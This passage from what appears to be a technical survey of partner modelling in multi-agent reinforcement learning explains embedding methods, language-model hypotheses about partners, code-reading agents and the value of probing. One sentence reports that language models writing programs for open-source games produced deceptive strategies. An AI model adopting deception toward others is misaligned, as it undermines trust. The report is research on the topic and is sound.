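An *encoder* turns the history so far, $h_t$, into an embedding $z_t = f(h_t)$. The ego agent's policy $\pi(a \mid o_t, z_t)$ takes this embedding as input along with the current observation $o_t$. Training adjusts the encoder to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible. Often, as in TALENTS, the loss measures the error of a second network, the *decoder*, in predicting something about the partner from the embedding. The embedding is small, so the encoder has to drop information that doesn't help the decoder.

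Reinforcement learning trains the policy, usually while the encoder is also being trained. In most of these methods, the reward signal updates the policy but not the encoder. This makes training more stable or reduces computation, but it also means that the embedding captures information that reduces the encoder's own loss, whether or not that information helps the ego agent earn more reward.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the ideas to three earlier methods. DRON (He and colleagues, 2016) blends several estimates of each action's value that correspond to different opponent strategies, and it relies on hand-made features of the opponent. Self Other-Modeling (Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) uses the ego agent's own policy to infer the partner's goal, and assumes that the goal comes from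 a known set. The Theory of Mind network (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) computes two embeddings, one for an agent's lasting character and one for its current mental state, but it only observed other agents and did not have to act with them.

### Imitating partners and telling them apart

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, combined two losses. For the first, they take two recorded episodes of the same agent, $e_1$ and $e_2$. The encoder computes an embedding from $e_2$, and the decoder uses it to predict the agent's actions in $e_1$:

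$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\sum_{(o,a) \in e_1} \log \pi_\phi\big(a \mid o, f(e_2)\big)$$

Because the two episodes are different, the encoder can lower the loss only by recording habits that carry over from one to the other. If they were the same episode, it could also lower the loss by recording details specific to that episode.

The second loss uses three embeddings: $r$ and $p$ from different episodes of the same agent, and $n$ from an episode of another agent.

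$$L_{\text{identify}} = \Big(1 + \exp\big(\lVert r-n\rVert - \lVert r-p\rVert\big)\Big)^{-2}$$

If $p$ and $n$ are equally far from $r$, this loss is 0.25. If the other agent's embedding is farther from $r$ than $p$ is by 2, the loss falls to 0.01, and if it is nearer by 2, the loss rises to 0.78. Training therefore pulls one agent's embeddings together and pushes different agents' embeddings apart. The full loss is $L_{\text{imitate}} + \lambda L_{\text{identify}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the identification loss.

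Grover and colleagues tested the embeddings in RoboSumo, a wrestling game for simulated four-legged robots. They trained 25 wrestlers, then trained new ones against five of them and tested the new ones against five others. The new wrestlers won nearly every match against their training opponents, with or without embeddings. Against the held-out opponents, they won more often if their policies received an embedding of the opponent, and embeddings trained with the combined loss worked best. The researchers also matched the new wrestlers against each other, although the encoder had not been trained on any of them. Those with combined-loss embeddings won 67% of their matches against those without embeddings.

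In a cooperative game, a speaker sends a message to a listener, which has to move to one of three landmarks, and the reward rises as the listener gets closer to it. Speakers with and without embeddings both averaged about −11.7 with their training listeners. With held-out listeners, speakers without embeddings averaged −19.0 and those with combined-loss embeddings averaged −17.2. The embeddings therefore recovered only about a quarter of the reward that speakers lost with unfamiliar listeners. The researchers had also made the task easier by keeping only the 14 listeners that had done best in their own training, because none of their methods could learn to speak to all 28 at once.

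The encoder needs the partner's own observations and actions, both in training and in use. These are easy to record in a simulator, but a robot has no access to what a worker sees. The remaining methods differ largely in how they deal with this problem.

### Reconstructing the partner's side from the ego agent's view

Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) present in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needs the partner's data only in training. The encoder reads the ego agent's own observations and past actions. At each step, the decoder has to reconstruct the partner's observation $o^p_t$ and action $a^p_t$:

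$$L_{\text{LIAM}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lVert \hat o(z_t) - o^p_t\rVert^2 - \log \hat p(a^p_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. The partner's data appear only as the correct answers. Once training is over, the designer discards the decoder and the ego agent works from what it can see itself.

For example, in one of the three test games, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They exchange messages, and different partners use different messages for the same colour. In one episode the ego agent is red. By step 7 its reconstruction of the partner's view wrongly suggests that the ego agent is blue, so it sets off for the blue landmark. It keeps sending messages and watching how the partner reacts, and after step 10 it turns towards the red landmark. Over many episodes, the reconstruction gives the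 ego agent's colour correctly more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

The other games were level-based foraging with limited sight, and a chase in which the ego agent is the prey. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version given the partner's data during play than to those of a recurrent network without a partner model. In the colour game, LIAM earned clearly less when it reconstructed only the partner's observations or only its actions than when it reconstructed both. A rival method that learned to identify which of ten policies the partner was following did almost as well as LIAM in that game, but it fell well behind with 100 policies, probably because the policy's identity alone gives the ego agent's policy too little information.

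These good results don't all come from modelling intent. In the colour game, the ego agent most needs to know its own colour, which is part of what the partner sees. The embeddings of a single partner policy also formed several separate clusters, which suggests that they encoded the situation as well as the policy. The main tests used the same partners as training. Papoudakis and colleagues also point out that if the partner's actions don't affect what the ego agent observes, the encoder can only learn an average over all the partners.

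LIAM's encoder is a recurrent network, which compresses its history into one running memory. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) instead uses a transformer, which can draw directly on any step in its recent history. It reads the ego agent's rewards, actions and observations as separate items and, like LIAM, is trained to reconstruct what the partners see and do. In four games, TransAM matched or exceeded the reward of a baseline that received the partners' current observations and actions. LIAM performed similarly, so the benefit of the transformer appears modest. The baseline apparently had no record of earlier steps from which to recognise a partner's habits, so it was not a true upper limit.

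### Predicting future actions with a belief

An ego agent may need to track its uncertainty about its partner as well as its best guess. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents (MeLIBA). To represent this uncertainty, MeLIBA's encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution $q_t$ over embeddings instead of a single embedding. The policy receives the distribution's mean and variance. Like the Theory of Mind network, MeLIBA divides the embedding into a lasting part $m$ and a part $m_t$ that can change at every step.

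The decoder has to predict all of the partner's future actions in the episode. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p(a^p_{t+1}, a^p_{t+2}, \dots \mid m, m_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big)$$

at each step, where the KL divergence measures how much the new belief differs from the previous one. This term penalises changes of belief, so the encoder learns to change it only when the new evidence improves the predictions enough. The sequence of curves thus imitates Bayesian updating.

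A repeated game of Chicken shows what the two parts do. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither swerves, both get −1. The ego agent plays 13 rounds with one of three partners. One swerves only after the ego agent has swerved once, another after two swerves in a row, and the third after three. The ego agent does best by swerving until its partner swerves too, which reveals the partner's type. It can then swerve just enough times to make the partner swerve in the next round, go straight in that round, and collect 8 points every second, third or fourth round.

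MeLIBA learned this plan. The lasting part of the embedding separated the three partner types after a step or two, and the changing part tracked the number of swerves. A version with only the lasting part failed to learn the plan, which requires both the partner's type and the count. An earlier method, which gave the policy a random sample from the belief instead of its mean and variance, did much worse still. This is some evidence that giving the policy information about uncertainty helps, though the earlier method did as well as MeLIBA in a second game.

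MeLIBA assumes that the ego agent sees the full state and all of the partner's actions, both during and after training. This assumption fits board games better than settings where the agent's view of its partner can be blocked, such as a kitchen divided by a wall.

### Learning without any data from the partner

Recording what a human partner observes is difficult even in training. Contrastive Learning-based Agent Modeling (CLAM) avoids this by using only the ego agent's own observations throughout. As Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the method cuts two windows from each recorded episode and blanks out some of the steps in one of them. A transformer turns each window into an embedding. For a batch of $N$ episodes, with embeddings $c_i$ and $c'_i$ for the two windows of episode $i$, the loss is

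$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(c_i \cdot c'_i/\delta)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(c_i \cdot c'_k/\delta)}$$

where $\delta$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores. This treats the problem as a multiple-choice test, in which the network has to find the other window from the same episode. With four episodes and equal scores for all of them, the loss is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the correct window's score is 3 higher than the rest (with $\delta = 1$), the loss falls to 0.14. Blanking out steps makes the network find the match from sparse information, which should help early in an episode, when the ego agent has seen little.

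Ma and colleagues report that CLAM improves reinforcement learning performance by at least 28% in cooperative and competitive tasks. However, its loss treats windows from different episodes as different even when the partner was the same. With ten equally common partners, this would affect about a tenth of those pairs. The network can also match windows by anything else that stays constant during an episode, such as the position of a landmark. Papoudakis and colleagues saw a similar problem with their own contrastive method, which was trained to match the ego agent's view of an episode with the partner's. It earned less reward than LIAM, and they believe it matched the two views using information visible in both, such as the partner's position.

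The table summarises what each method needs. The last row is the mixture of encoders in the 2026 work by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues.

| Method | What the loss makes the embedding keep | Data in training | Data in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover and colleagues | The partner's habits, and what distinguishes it from other agents | Partner's observations and actions | The same |
| LIAM | What the partner sees and does now | Ego agent's data, plus partner's observations and actions | Ego agent's observations and actions |
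| TransAM | The same as LIAM | The same as LIAM, plus ego agent's rewards | Ego agent's observations, actions and rewards |
| MeLIBA | What the partner will do later, with uncertainty | Full state, all actions and ego agent's rewards | The same |
| CLAM | What stays constant within an episode | Ego agent's observations | The same |
| MIX | A weighted mixture of four predictions | Ego agent's data, plus partner's observations and actions | Ego agent's observations and actions |

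### Mixing several kinds of intent

Each of these losses fixes in advance what "intent" means. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the right definition depends on the game. A rock-paper-scissors player only needs to know the opponent's next move, while a chess player also needs to know how the position is likely to develop.

The MIX method trains four encoders at once. Three predict the partner's next action, the partner's current observation, and the state one or two steps ahead. The fourth predicts the ego agent's total reward over the next few steps, using a contrastive loss that matches each embedding with the reward that followed it. LILI, an earlier method, also predicted rewards but held the embedding constant throughout an episode.

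A further layer converts the four embeddings to vectors $e^1, \dots, e^4$ of equal length, and a *gate* computes the weights with which to add them up:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k, \qquad [w^1,\dots,w^4] = \text{softmax}\big(g(e^1,\dots,e^4)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own weight, and the four weights for a coordinate sum to one. Each encoder learns only from its own prediction loss, but reinforcement learning trains the gate together with the policy. The reward can therefore determine which predictions the policy receives, unlike in LIAM or MeLIBA.

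The researchers tested each encoder alone and the mixture (MIX) in a chase with limited sight, level-based foraging, a football scenario and Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game. Every single encoder did poorly in at least one game. The reward encoder was the best of the four in the chase and in foraging but weak in Kuhn poker, where the ego agent most needs to infer a hidden card. The encoder for the partner's observation did best there, slightly better than MIX. The action encoder was generally weak but did well in football. MIX matched the best single encoder in the chase and beat all four in foraging and football.

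MIX usually matched or beat the other complete methods, including LIAM and MeLIBA. Its lead was largest when the opponents differed most from each other. In foraging, a method that predicts future states performed as well as MIX when the opponents were more alike. All the methods did worse against held-out opponents, which the football test did not include.

MIX has four encoders and the competing methods have one, so extra capacity might explain its gains. The researchers tested this by training one encoder of the same total size on all four predictions. It did worse than MIX in foraging and football, and in a version of the chase with full visibility it did no better than an agent with no partner model. This supports their explanation that different predictions interfere with each other when they share a network. MIX adds little training time, taking 4.3 hours on the chase compared with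 3.2 without a partner model and 25.6 for MeLIBA.

They also give a theoretical argument for the reward encoder. Let $G$ be the ego agent's total discounted reward from now on and $r_{1:n}$ its next $n$ rewards. Then

$$\mathcal{H}(G \mid o, z) \le \mathcal{H}(r_{1:n}) - I(z; r_{1:n}) + C$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the next $n$ rewards. The constant $C$ accounts for everything after those $n$ steps. This limit on the uncertainty about the return falls as the embedding provides more information about the next $n$ rewards.

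That should help the ego agent estimate how well it is doing, but does not guarantee that the agent will do better, because the rewards depend on what it currently does. For example, a drilling robot that always waits earns 0 with both efficient and safe workers, so an embedding can predict its reward perfectly without distinguishing between them. Random exploration during training reduces this problem, because the robot will sometimes drill early and get different rewards with the two kinds of worker.

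### Embeddings that record style

Two players can have recognisable habits, such as hesitating in corners or always turning left first, yet call for the same response. A loss that rewards recognition encourages the encoder to record such habits. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested recognition and payoff prediction separately in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*. They used Kuhn poker, which has 12 distinct decision situations, and Leduc poker, which has 936. The players were neural networks with random weights, initialised to behave differently.

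For each kind of embedding, a fitted linear formula predicted the player's average payoff against an opponent who plays at random, and another formula predicted the payoff when two given players meet. The scores below are the reductions in squared error compared with always predicting the average payoff. For recognition, a linear classifier had to identify which of 500 players had produced a new recording, where guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. The contrastive encoder uses a transformer and learns to match two recordings of the same player against different opponents.

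| Test | Game | Compressed network weights | Contrastive encoder | Grover and colleagues' encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against random play | Kuhn | 0% | 71% | 72% |
| Payoff against random play | Leduc | 0% | 28% | 32% |
| Payoff of a given pair | Kuhn | −10% | 47% | 52% |
| Payoff of a given pair | Leduc | −5% | 9% | 19% |
| Player recognised | Kuhn | – | 48% | 26% |
| Player recognised | Leduc | – | 58% | 39% |

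The contrastive encoder was much better at recognising players, but Grover and colleagues' encoder was better at predicting payoffs. The difference in payoff prediction was slight in Kuhn poker but substantial for pairs in Leduc poker. This suggests that learning to imitate a player preserves more of what affects the result than learning to recognise her does. The two encoders also have different architectures, so their losses may not fully explain the difference. The compressed weights failed even though a network's weights determine everything the player does, because a simple formula can't extract her payoff from those weights.

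Predicting a partner's actions well doesn't guarantee high returns either. Wallace and colleagues tested a method that combines imitation with a contrastive loss. It predicted the partners' actions at least as well as TransAM in three of four games, yet it had the lowest returns in most of them. In a game where three agents have to cover three landmarks, they also tried averaging TransAM's embeddings over time instead of using the latest one. Its prediction accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, but its average return only fell from −48.8 to −49.4. Evidently, most of the actions it no longer predicted correctly made little difference to what the ego agent should do.

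### What training on a population can guarantee

MeLIBA has its theoretical basis in a more general result, which also covers networks without a decoder. Suppose each episode draws a partner $p$ from a training population with probability $P(p)$, and the ego agent's policy can depend on the whole history $h$. After that history, the expected return from taking action $a$ and playing optimally afterwards is an average over the partners who could have produced it:

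$$Q(h,a) = \sum_p P(p \mid h)\, Q_p(h,a)$$

Here $Q_p(h,a)$ is the expected return with partner $p$ if the ego agent takes $a$ and then follows that same optimal policy. The weights $P(p \mid h)$ are the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The policy with the highest average return over the population must choose an action that maximises $Q(h,a)$ after every history that can occur. It therefore acts as if it kept a correct belief and planned with it, which includes giving up immediate reward to learn about the partner when the information is expected to raise later reward by more. Such a policy is called *Bayes-optimal*. As Zintgraf and colleagues note, an ordinary recurrent network can in principle learn one from rewards alone.

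The training population acts as the prior, whether or not the designer intended this. With the two-thirds threshold from the drilling example, an optimally trained robot will drill after a new worker's first screw if four out of five of its training partners were efficient. With the same worker, it will wait if only half of them were.

The guarantee also requires a network large enough to represent the best policy, and training that finds that policy or comes close to it. A policy with a high average can still do badly with some kinds of partner. If one kind appears in 1% of training episodes, losing 10 points in each one lowers the average by only 0.1 points, which is easy to miss.

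The guarantee does not apply to a partner unlike those in the population. In the game of Chicken, going straight every round would earn 8 points a round with a partner who always swerves. But none of the three training partners would swerve in the first round, so the network was never trained to respond to such an opening. It might exploit the new partner or keep swerving for 1 point a round. Its response depends on how it generalises, and only tests with held-out partners can show how well it does so.

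### Embeddings that the policy ignores

Training can fall short of the optimum even with familiar partners, because the network has to learn both to recognise its partner and to use that information. Zintgraf and colleagues found a likely case of this in their second game, where two agents collect coloured coins and bring them to the correct bank. Some partners collect only one colour and another alternates, so the ego agent should go for the colour its partner will leave. MeLIBA scored 10.1 on average, a recurrent network without a decoder scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3.

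A simple classifier could identify the partner's type from the recurrent network's memory to some extent, and more accurately as the episode went on. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned to use this information, though it probably used some of it, since it scored far above the policy that could not adapt. Still, the result illustrates why a successful classifier is weak evidence of partner modelling. Even random networks can preserve traces of the partner's behaviour, so Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also ran their classifier on an untrained encoder as a baseline. The trained encoder did better in all three games where they made the comparison.

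One can test whether a policy depends on its embedding by replacing the embedding. Grover and colleagues gave their trained wrestlers either the embedding of a random other opponent or a vector of zeros. Both replacements made the wrestlers win less often, so the policy was using the embedding. Wins fell most with the zeros, perhaps because no such vector appeared in training.

Wang and colleagues made a stricter comparison by training a second policy with random vectors from the start. In Leduc poker, a policy that received its opponent's compressed weights averaged 2.12, and one that received random vectors averaged 2.29, so the weights evidently didn't help. Wang and colleagues had more success with a population whose members all share one network, where an input vector selects which member the network plays as. A policy that received these vectors averaged 0.26, compared with 0.08 for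 one that received random vectors. The best possible responses would have averaged 0.92, so the policy achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain from knowing the opponent.

### Unreliable confidence

The robot with four efficient workers for every safe one needs a reliable probability to decide whether to drill, and most embeddings don't provide one. LIAM reconstructs the ego agent's colour as three numbers that can be below 0 or above 1, so the largest may be a reasonable guess but can't be read as a probability. The red agent had no calibrated measure of the risk that it was wrong when it set off for the blue landmark. Confidence is especially doubtful early in an episode, because Wallace and colleagues found that TransAM's embeddings then add little to what the ego agent can already see.

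MeLIBA's variance is a more serious attempt to measure uncertainty, and in Chicken it shrank as the ego agent learned about its partner. But its bell curve has only one peak, so if the evidence fits two very different kinds of partner, the mean may lie between them, close to the embedding of a third kind that the evidence rules out. The policy can learn to interpret such cases when they are common in training.

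Papoudakis and colleagues also tested a version of LIAM that produces a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, and it achieved lower returns than the standard version. They think the penalty on changes in belief made the embeddings less informative. However, their policy received only the mean of the distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing the variance would have helped.

Even a well-trained variance can be misleading when the partner is unfamiliar. The encoder has learned how quickly its uncertainty should shrink as it tells the training partners apart. If a new partner's first few moves resemble those of one training partner, the variance will shrink as it would for that partner. The policy then receives a confident description of the training partner instead of the new one, much as a belief over a fixed list of types can settle on the wrong type.

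## Describing partners in language or program code

Fixed lists of types and trained encoders both work best with the kinds of partner their designers prepared for. A person playing rock-paper-scissors against a stranger needs neither a list nor a training population. After a few rounds she may suspect that he always plays whatever would have beaten her last move, and she can test the idea in the next round. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can propose such ideas as sentences or short programs. The ego agent then needs a way to tell good proposals from bad ones.

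### Hypotheses in sentences

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built such an ego agent around the language model GPT-4. In one of their test games, two players walk around a grid collecting items that stand for rock, paper or scissors, and then duel with what they have collected. The agent works in a loop:

1. It stores the course of play, including earlier duels, as text.
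2. The language model reads this record, along with the best earlier hypotheses, and writes a new hypothesis about the partner's strategy.
3. For the new hypothesis and up to five old ones, the language model predicts what the partner will play next.
4. After the duel, the agent raises the value of each hypothesis that predicted correctly and lowers the others.
5. The language model plans against the best hypothesis, and a pathfinding program carries out the moves.

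The value $V$ of a hypothesis changes by the rule

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a value passes 0.7, the agent relies on that hypothesis and stops generating new ones. If $V$ starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row. A single wrong prediction always brings the value back below 0.7, because even a perfect value of 1 falls to 0.4.

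The agent therefore reacts quickly when its partner changes strategy. Cross and colleagues describe the rule as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but it handles random behaviour poorly. If a partner plays rock 80% of the time, the hypothesis that she favours rock predicts 80% of duels correctly but has an average value of only 0.6, so the agent will keep abandoning it even though it is correct.

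They tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, and compared it with three other GPT-4 agents and two methods trained by reinforcement learning. In the two-player duelling game, it had the highest average reward in all nine scenarios. Against a partner who always plays rock, it earned 50.5 and the next best agent 17.9. Against one who always counters the ego agent's last move, it led by only 23.2 to 21.1, a difference too small to mean much with five episodes per agent. In a cooking game, it scored 628 to the runner-up's 403 with a skilled partner, but only 427 to 398 with an unhelpful one. This is what one would expect if the gains come from modelling the partner.

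In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a reinforcement learning method called OPRE earned more than Cross and colleagues' agent in eight of ten scenarios. They suggest that OPRE collects items more efficiently, since their agent often crossed the map for items it could have found near its starting point.

GPT-4 sometimes wrote the right hypothesis without the scoring step, but not consistently, and rewards rose when the agent tested its hypotheses and kept the best ones. The agent still needed the rules of each game in its prompts, and 1,000 steps of play cost about $10. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores are mostly of historical interest, but later work continues the approach. *EpiAgent* (2026) has a language model predict the opponent's reply from a written belief about her type and style. The prompt also includes the action the ego agent has chosen, so the prediction can depend on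 that action.

### Hypotheses as programs

A language model has to reinterpret a sentence describing the partner for every prediction, which is slow and may give different answers. A program takes little compute to run and has a fixed meaning. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a language model for many short Python programs that could explain the partner's actions. Their method, ROTE, assumes that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, one can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where she is going.

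Each program $\lambda$ picks one action $\hat a$ in each situation. Since real partners deviate from scripts, ROTE adds some noise:

$$P(a \mid o, \lambda) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon & \text{if } a = \hat a \\ \epsilon/(|A|-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $o$ is the current observation and $|A|$ is the number of actions. Bayes' rule then gives each program a weight, just as it does for types, and ROTE averages the forecasts of the most probable programs. If there are six actions and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, for example, a correct prediction has probability 0.9 and each alternative 0.02. One extra correct prediction therefore multiplies a program's odds by 45.

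One test used Construction, a grid world with coloured blocks, where ROTE predicted a partner's next ten actions from 20 observed steps. Each partner was either a person or one of ten hand-written scripts. Another test used Partnr, a household simulator in which language-model agents do chores, and ROTE predicted which of 19 kinds of action an agent would take next. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the best version of each method. AutoToM uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs, then applies inverse planning.

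| Partner | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts in Construction | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in Construction | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Random guessing in Construction would be right about 17% of the time, so the other two methods were close to chance at predicting people's later actions. ROTE also outperformed a network trained to imitate the partner. When a scripted agent moved to a new map, ROTE's old programs still predicted the agent's actions better than the other methods did.

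Jha and colleagues also report that ROTE predicts people's next actions as well as other people do, but this is true only on average. ROTE did better on some repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, while people were much better on goal-directed ones, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The players had also been asked to act out the ten scripts, which suits a method that looks for scripts. The experiments measured only predictions, so they don't show how much an ego agent would gain by acting on them.

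### What scoring can guarantee

Written hypotheses have two advantages over embeddings and fixed lists. A designer can read a program that puts toys on chairs and see what it assumes about the partner, which she can't do with a vector of eight numbers. The language model can also propose behaviour that she never thought of. But nobody knows how likely it is to propose the right program, whereas the designer knows what is on a fixed list. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 30 independent attempts will all fail 55% of the time, and if the chance is 0.1%, they will all fail 97% of the time.

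Bayesian scoring restores a guarantee only over the proposed hypotheses. If the ego agent starts with 30 equally likely programs and keeps them all, the earlier bound on logarithmic scores still applies, but relative to the best of the 30 instead of the true program. Whatever the partner does, the agent's averaged forecasts score at most $\ln 30$, or about 3.4, below the forecasts of the best proposed program.

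Even the best program may predict the partner poorly. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a program that is right half the time gives the partner's actual actions a geometric mean probability of 0.13, compared with 0.17 for a model that treats all six actions as equally likely.

The guarantee also applies only to actions taken after the proposals. A language model that has seen 20 actions could write a program that lists them, so a perfect fit to those actions is weak evidence for the program. ROTE scores its programs on the same actions the language model used to write them, and relies on asking for short programs to discourage such lists. Cross and colleagues score each hypothesis on later predictions, which is a fairer test but takes more rounds of play.

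As with fixed types, even a program that predicts well may describe the wrong cause of the partner's behaviour. One Construction script follows the outer wall clockwise, while another plans routes from corner to corner and avoids coloured blocks. If there are no blocks along the wall, both can produce the same loop, and a language model could write a convincing account of either.

### Results with newer models

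*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can recover hidden programs, and whether experiments help. The targets were 75 programs for five games. Twelve language models watched a target play, wrote code to reproduce its behaviour and revised the code over five rounds. They could also experiment by writing opponents designed to reveal how the target behaved. In a snake game, for instance, GPT-5 inferred that its target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and chose vertical moves to break ties.

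The main score is the percentage of the gap between a simple starter program's actions and the target's that the model's code closed. It ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. In a comparison of four models, designing opponents reduced the error in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, DeepSeek v4 Pro's average error fell from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's only from 0.16 to 0.15, while the two weaker models gained almost nothing. Since most of these gains were small, the models evidently learned mostly from watching.

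Rahmani and colleagues also tried a Bayesian method based on ROTE, which chose among five programs after a single round of observation. With GPT-5 its error was 0.23, clearly worse than the 0.16 from repeated revision without experiments. The Bayesian method had less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of revision, but choosing among five programs can't help if none of them is good. Recovered code also helped the models, especially the weaker ones, write strategies to beat the target. Language models had also written the targets, so the models' proposals probably covered these programs better than they would cover human behaviour.

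Inferring a partner's beliefs seems harder than using them. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play a repeated two-action game of hide-and-seek, where the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice. Some opponents were programs with explicit beliefs about the other player, so their true beliefs were known. When GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's true belief, it chose the best action 96% of the time, up from 67%, although this test covered only 54 decisions. When it had to infer the belief from the history of play, its reports were less accurate than a constant guess, with a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.013. Asking for these reports also did not significantly improve its forecasts of the opponent's actions.

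Describing the opponent in writing can still improve play. Against one opponent, GPT-5.4 earned 9 more points per 50-round match as the hider when it had to state the opponent's strategy and likely next move before acting, but it had no clear gain as the seeker. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored over 25 points lower in either role when it had to do the same against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Good play is therefore poor evidence that a written description of the partner is correct.

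### When the partner's code is visible

An ego agent that can read its partner's code does not need to infer that code from the partner's actions. Game theorists use the term *program equilibrium* for stable outcomes between players who submit programs that can read each other's code. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another because the other player's program would then defect.

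Reading a partner's policy directly is impractical when the policy is a neural network, because another network cannot easily interpret its millions of weights, but language models can read source code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code, and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) optimises such programs iteratively. A language model reads the partner's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using the rewards and any error messages from running it. The procedure alternates between the two players and keeps the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

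With the model o4-mini, the procedure quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games. In one of them, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, 7 if both choose the second, and −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Responding to the partner's code can't fully explain this success. If the partner's program always chose the second action, the best response would be the second action too, and the pair would stay at 7. The prompt describes the game, so the language model may have just picked the action with the highest payoff.

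In a cooperative version of level-based foraging, results were unstable and got worse in the later steps. The finished programs also do not read each other during play, so they lack the conditional cooperation of the prisoner's dilemma example. Lin and colleagues tested only games where cooperation benefits both players, so a partner had no reason to disguise its code.

A policy written as code can also contain its own partner models. One program in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) keeps several predictors and scores them during play. It uses the best-scoring one to predict its own next move, as the opponent might do, and then assumes that the opponent will counter that move. The program needs only the history of play.

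### Language models as unfamiliar partners

If the partner is itself a language model, the two agents can talk to each other. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on small mazes, each first alone and then with a copy of itself. In the joint version, each agent saw only about half the cells, and both had to agree on every move. As a control, a single model received both half-maps.

Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone, and small models distilled from larger ones often had especially large drops. Unfamiliarity with the partner can't fully explain this, since no partner is more familiar than a copy. When two different models were paired, the order in which they spoke mattered. The stronger o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. o3 explained its coordinates and asked for the missing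 information when it went first, but partly copied its partner's less careful style when it went second. Weaker models also did substantially better when o3 wrote just the first message and they took over from there. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In one failed game, the first agent gave coordinates as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way, so mentioning them could not reveal the mistake. The hidden intent here is a convention, and only two hypotheses about it are likely. Either agent could have distinguished them with one question, by asking what the other saw at a cell such as (1,2), where the asker's own map showed different things under the two readings.

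## Planning before the partner's intent is known

An ego agent that is unsure of its partner's intent has to decide whether to act on its current beliefs or learn more first. One question would have cleared up the confusion in the maze, but asking takes time, and most other ways of learning about a partner have drawbacks too.

### What a probe is worth

After the partner went left, left and right at the junctions, the ego agent believed with probability 0.67 that she was type A. Suppose it must now choose between two actions, one suited to each type. The reward is 10 if the action matches the partner's type and 0 otherwise. If the ego agent acts at once, it should choose the action suited to type A, which has an expected reward of 6.7.

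Suppose the ego agent can first probe once, for instance by edging towards an exit and watching how she reacts. Probing reduces the reward by 1, and her reaction indicates her true type 90% of the time. A reaction that indicates A raises the belief in A to 0.95, and one that indicates B lowers it to 0.18. In both cases the ego agent should act on the type her reaction indicates, so probing first gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.0.

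The *value of information* is the rise in expected payoff before subtracting the probe's cost, here 9.0 − 6.7 = 2.3. All of it comes from cases where the partner's reaction changes the ego agent's choice. If the belief in A were above 0.9, the ego agent would choose the action for A however the partner reacted, so the probe would have no value. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the probe has some value, but less than its cost. Acting immediately on a belief of $p$ has an expected payoff of $10p$, which exceeds probing's net payoff of 8 when $p$ is above 0.8.

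These figures assume a single probe. With unlimited probes, the ego agent would probe again after a reaction that suggested B. The value would rise only to about 8.07, and probing would stop being worthwhile at a belief of about 0.84.

### A recursion over beliefs

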